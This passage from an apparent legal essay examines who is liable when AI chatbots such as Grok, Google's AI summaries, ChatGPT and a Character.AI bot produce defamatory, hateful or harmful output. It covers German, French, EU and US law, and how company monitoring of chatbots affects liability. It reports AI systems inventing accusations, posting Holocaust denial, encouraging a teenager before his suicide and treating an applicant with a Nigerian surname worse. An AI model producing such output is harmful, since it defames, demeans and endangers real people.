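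As of late August 2026, the request for formal investigation was the latest known step. Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was repeating the call in a forthcoming book, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). The judges may also struggle to get evidence from the United States. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the US Justice Department told French authorities it would not help them investigate X.

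### Whose words are they?

Under Article 6 of the EU's DSA, a hosting service, such as a website that stores what its users write, is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content and acts quickly once it does. Without this defence, a platform with billions of posts would have to check each one or close. Wery (2026), in *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l’hébergeur*, describes courts as becoming stricter about which platforms count as hosts, even for users' posts.

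The defence fits the platform in the earlier example, which merely carries a post by the news company's bot. The news company is the platform's user. The defence does not fit the news company itself, because its bot made the accusation in reply to a person's question about the burglary. It might apply to the company if that person had dictated the whole reply and the bot had repeated it word for word.

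Two German courts have ruled on text that a company's own AI wrote. In the first case, the campaign group Campact objected to an August 2025 reply in which Grok listed it among organisations that depended heavily on state money. Campact said it received none. Hamburg's regional court banned the claim in a preliminary injunction that September (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had a chance to comment but offered no evidence.

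The Hamburg court held that xAI had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them on its account. It rejected the idea that readers would discount a claim because software had written it, and thought they would be more inclined to believe Grok because it describes its answers as based on facts. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court could hear the case because the post was in German and aimed at German users.

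In May 2026, a Munich regional court went into much more detail (LG München I, 2026). When people searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", an AI summary above Google's search results answered yes, described dishonest billing practices and connected the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business, which did not mention the publisher.

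Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court disagreed. It rejected the hosting defence and held Google directly responsible because the summary contained conclusions and wording that were not in the sources, and only Google could influence the software that produced it.

The judges also explained why AI summaries should not get the leniency that German courts give search engines. A search engine cannot contact the author of every page it lists, but Google could compare its own summary with the pages behind it. People can also use the web without such summaries. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher might have no remedy, since it could not sue the other websites for an accusation they never made.

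This reasoning applies easily to a hateful post, because it concerns who is responsible for the words, not their content. But these are preliminary rulings by first-instance courts, and higher courts may disagree. The rulings also protected named organisations. The imam could use them against the news company, but a Muslim reader whom the bot had not named would probably find it much harder, since German courts rarely let individuals sue over an insult to so large a group.

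Holocaust denial is an exception. In 1979 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for a man whose Jewish grandfather had died in Auschwitz. It held that people of Jewish descent in Germany have a personal right to recognition of the Nazi persecution, and that anyone who denies the murders insults each of them. Combined with the Hamburg ruling, this suggests that a Jewish resident of Germany could get an injunction against xAI without proving anyone's intent if Grok posted its Auschwitz claims there.

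### Section 230 and the First Amendment

US law gives platforms stronger protection. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". Courts have generally applied this rule even after the service learns that a post is defamatory. If the imam reported the bot's reply and the social network ignored him, the network could lose its defence in Europe but would normally keep it in the United States.

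Section 230 does not protect a service for content it helps to create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's developer seems to meet that definition, since its model generated the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it does not cover text from generative AI.

Companies can still reasonably argue against being held responsible, because a model's sentences derive from text that other people wrote, and an answer may only restate a web page that the user asked it to summarise. That argument is strongest when the model quotes a source closely, and weak for the accusation against the imam, which appears in no source.

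Losing Section 230 would matter less for hate than for defamation because the US Supreme Court recognises no general First Amendment exception for hate speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish incitement only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Threats and targeted harassment can also be unlawful. The remark that Muslims shield criminals is none of these, so a US court would almost certainly dismiss a claim based on it alone, whether a columnist or a chatbot had written it.

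| Part of the bot's reply | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation against the imam | He can probably get an injunction against the news company, and damages if it was at fault | He can sue the news company for defamation but has to prove fault |
| Remark about Muslims | Possibly a crime if someone intended it; a civil claim is doubtful | Almost certainly no claim |

### What US courts have decided about chatbots

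In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The journalist soon realised this was false and did not publish it. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings about errors. It also found no proof of negligence and held that Walters could not recover damages.

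The result in *Walters* looks opposite to the German ones, but the facts explain much of the difference. One sceptical reader saw the claim about Walters in a private chat, while Grok's claim about Campact stayed on a public page for weeks. A US judge could accept the reasoning in *Walters* and still rule for the imam. The courts do seem to disagree about warnings. The Munich judges thought that people's general awareness that AI makes errors did not excuse a summary that readers could take as complete in itself.

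The other main early ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came that same month and concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge allowed most of his mother's claims to go ahead, including product liability claims over the app's design. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point.

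*Garcia* could apply to hateful output that leads to physical harm, for example if a chatbot encouraged a user's hatred of a neighbour until he attacked her. It does not help someone whom the output only insulted, because product liability mostly covers injury to people and property. The judge also distinguished between the app's design and the ideas its characters expressed, which would be an obstacle to a claim that a chatbot was defective because it voiced racist opinions.

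Neither case settled whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) was still urging US courts in June 2026 to hold the companies accountable. He is right that someone should be liable for false accusations and physical injuries. But US judges would have no law to apply to most hate speech, even if they accepted every argument about who wrote the text.

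### Can monitoring make a company more liable?

In 1991 a New York federal court cleared the online service CompuServe of defamation because it had not reviewed what appeared on one of its forums. Four years later a state court held Prodigy, another online service, liable as a publisher, largely because it did moderate its message boards. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to reverse the Prodigy decision, and Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act similarly states that a host does not lose its protection from liability merely by searching for illegal content in good faith.

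Those provisions protect companies that check other people's words. A company that checks its own chatbot may have no such protection, so its monitoring could again be used against it. Its logs could show that a classifier flagged the reply about the imam at 9 a.m. and that nobody acted until evening. In US defamation law, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and records of ignored warnings could prove that.

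Whether a company benefits from monitoring therefore depends on the liability rule. Suppose a bot posts 14 unlawful falsehoods in a year, and reasonable monitoring would catch five of them before they caused harm. The table shows how many falsehoods the company would be liable for under each rule.

| The company answers for | Does not monitor | Monitors and acts | Monitors but ignores the warnings |
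|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only what it knew about | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| What it knew or should have found | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Every unlawful falsehood | 14 | 9 | 14 |

The first rule makes monitoring a legal risk with no legal benefit. The second and third give a company the same incentive to monitor, because under either one it avoids five cases by monitoring and acting. For the nine falsehoods that reasonable monitoring would miss, the second rule leaves the victims to bear the harm, while the third makes the company pay for it. The third rule is also more likely to make the company block lawful answers, though the company might invest in better detection instead.

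Good monitoring should probably reduce damages and fines but not the duty to remove a falsehood. German law is similar in that an injunction requires no fault but damages normally do. The imam needs the accusation taken down however careful the news company was. If the company tested the bot, answered complaints promptly and still missed one reply, it has a fair argument against paying much. The Georgia court reasoned similarly when it considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors.

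The Munich court considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publisher had complained twice. A company that wants credit for its monitoring needs a better complaints channel than Google provided in this case. Google replied to the first complaint that it could not process messages sent to that address and pointed the publisher to an online form. Three weeks after the publisher's warning letter, Google asked for more information.

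A court also needs a way to tell useful monitoring from monitoring done for show. xAI gave the public only a vague promise to monitor Grok, but a judge could ask for the staffing rota and the record of how staff handled each flag. American judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Keeping one person watching public posts around the clock would cost about $175,000 a year at the wage assumed earlier. With one serious failure every two years, this monitoring would have to prevent at least $350,000 of harm each time to be worthwhile.

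That test works badly for hate speech because it is hard to assign a monetary value to the harm. If the post is lawful, as it usually is in the United States, a court would count the harm as zero.

### What victims can obtain

Removal is the most realistic remedy, but courts are slow. Grok posted its claim about Campact on August 6, 2025, and it was still online when the Hamburg court ruled 48 days later. The Munich judgment came 115 days after the publisher's warning letter, and Google's summary had already changed by then. Grok's Auschwitz post had a million views within two days. Only a complaint to the company might get such output removed before the first wave of readers sees it.

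An injunction is more useful for preventing repetition. Both German courts threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each further breach. To comply, a company can filter out answers that connect the claimant's name with the banned claim. This is much quicker than retraining the model, but the filter may miss the same accusation in different words. Such an order would be hard to enforce in the United States, because a 2010 federal law stops US courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. A company with users and revenue in Germany still has good reason to obey.

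A correction should reach the people who saw the original. For the imam, the news company itself should post a statement in the same thread. In a private chat, only the company can find out who received a false answer, and it may have deleted the records after 30 days.

Compensation is harder to get. Neither German claimant sought damages in those proceedings, and the €10,000 figure in the Hamburg ruling is the value the court used to calculate legal costs. A living person can also claim under EU data protection law for harm from false personal data, but the Munich publisher could not because it is a company. The DSA gives users a right to compensation when a service breaches its duties under the act, but the people demeaned in a hateful post may never have used the service.

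New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026. They allow claims for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for discrimination alone. A teenager who became ill after a chatbot's sustained abuse might therefore have a claim without proving negligence.

The largest gap in compensation is for insults against a group, because no particular person can claim the loss. France partly fills this gap by allowing established anti-racism organisations to join some criminal cases and ask for damages. If the judges send the Holocaust denial charge to trial, these organisations could seek compensation from whoever the court convicts.

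The applicant with the Nigerian surname, whom the letting agent's chatbot treated worse, has a different kind of claim. EU law bans racial discrimination in housing, and once the facts suggest unequal treatment, the landlord's side must explain it. She would not need to show that anyone intended to discriminate or that the reply was offensive. But her only evidence is the polite refusal she received. To show that the treatment may have been unequal, she would need a paired test or the agent's records of how the chatbot answered other applicants.
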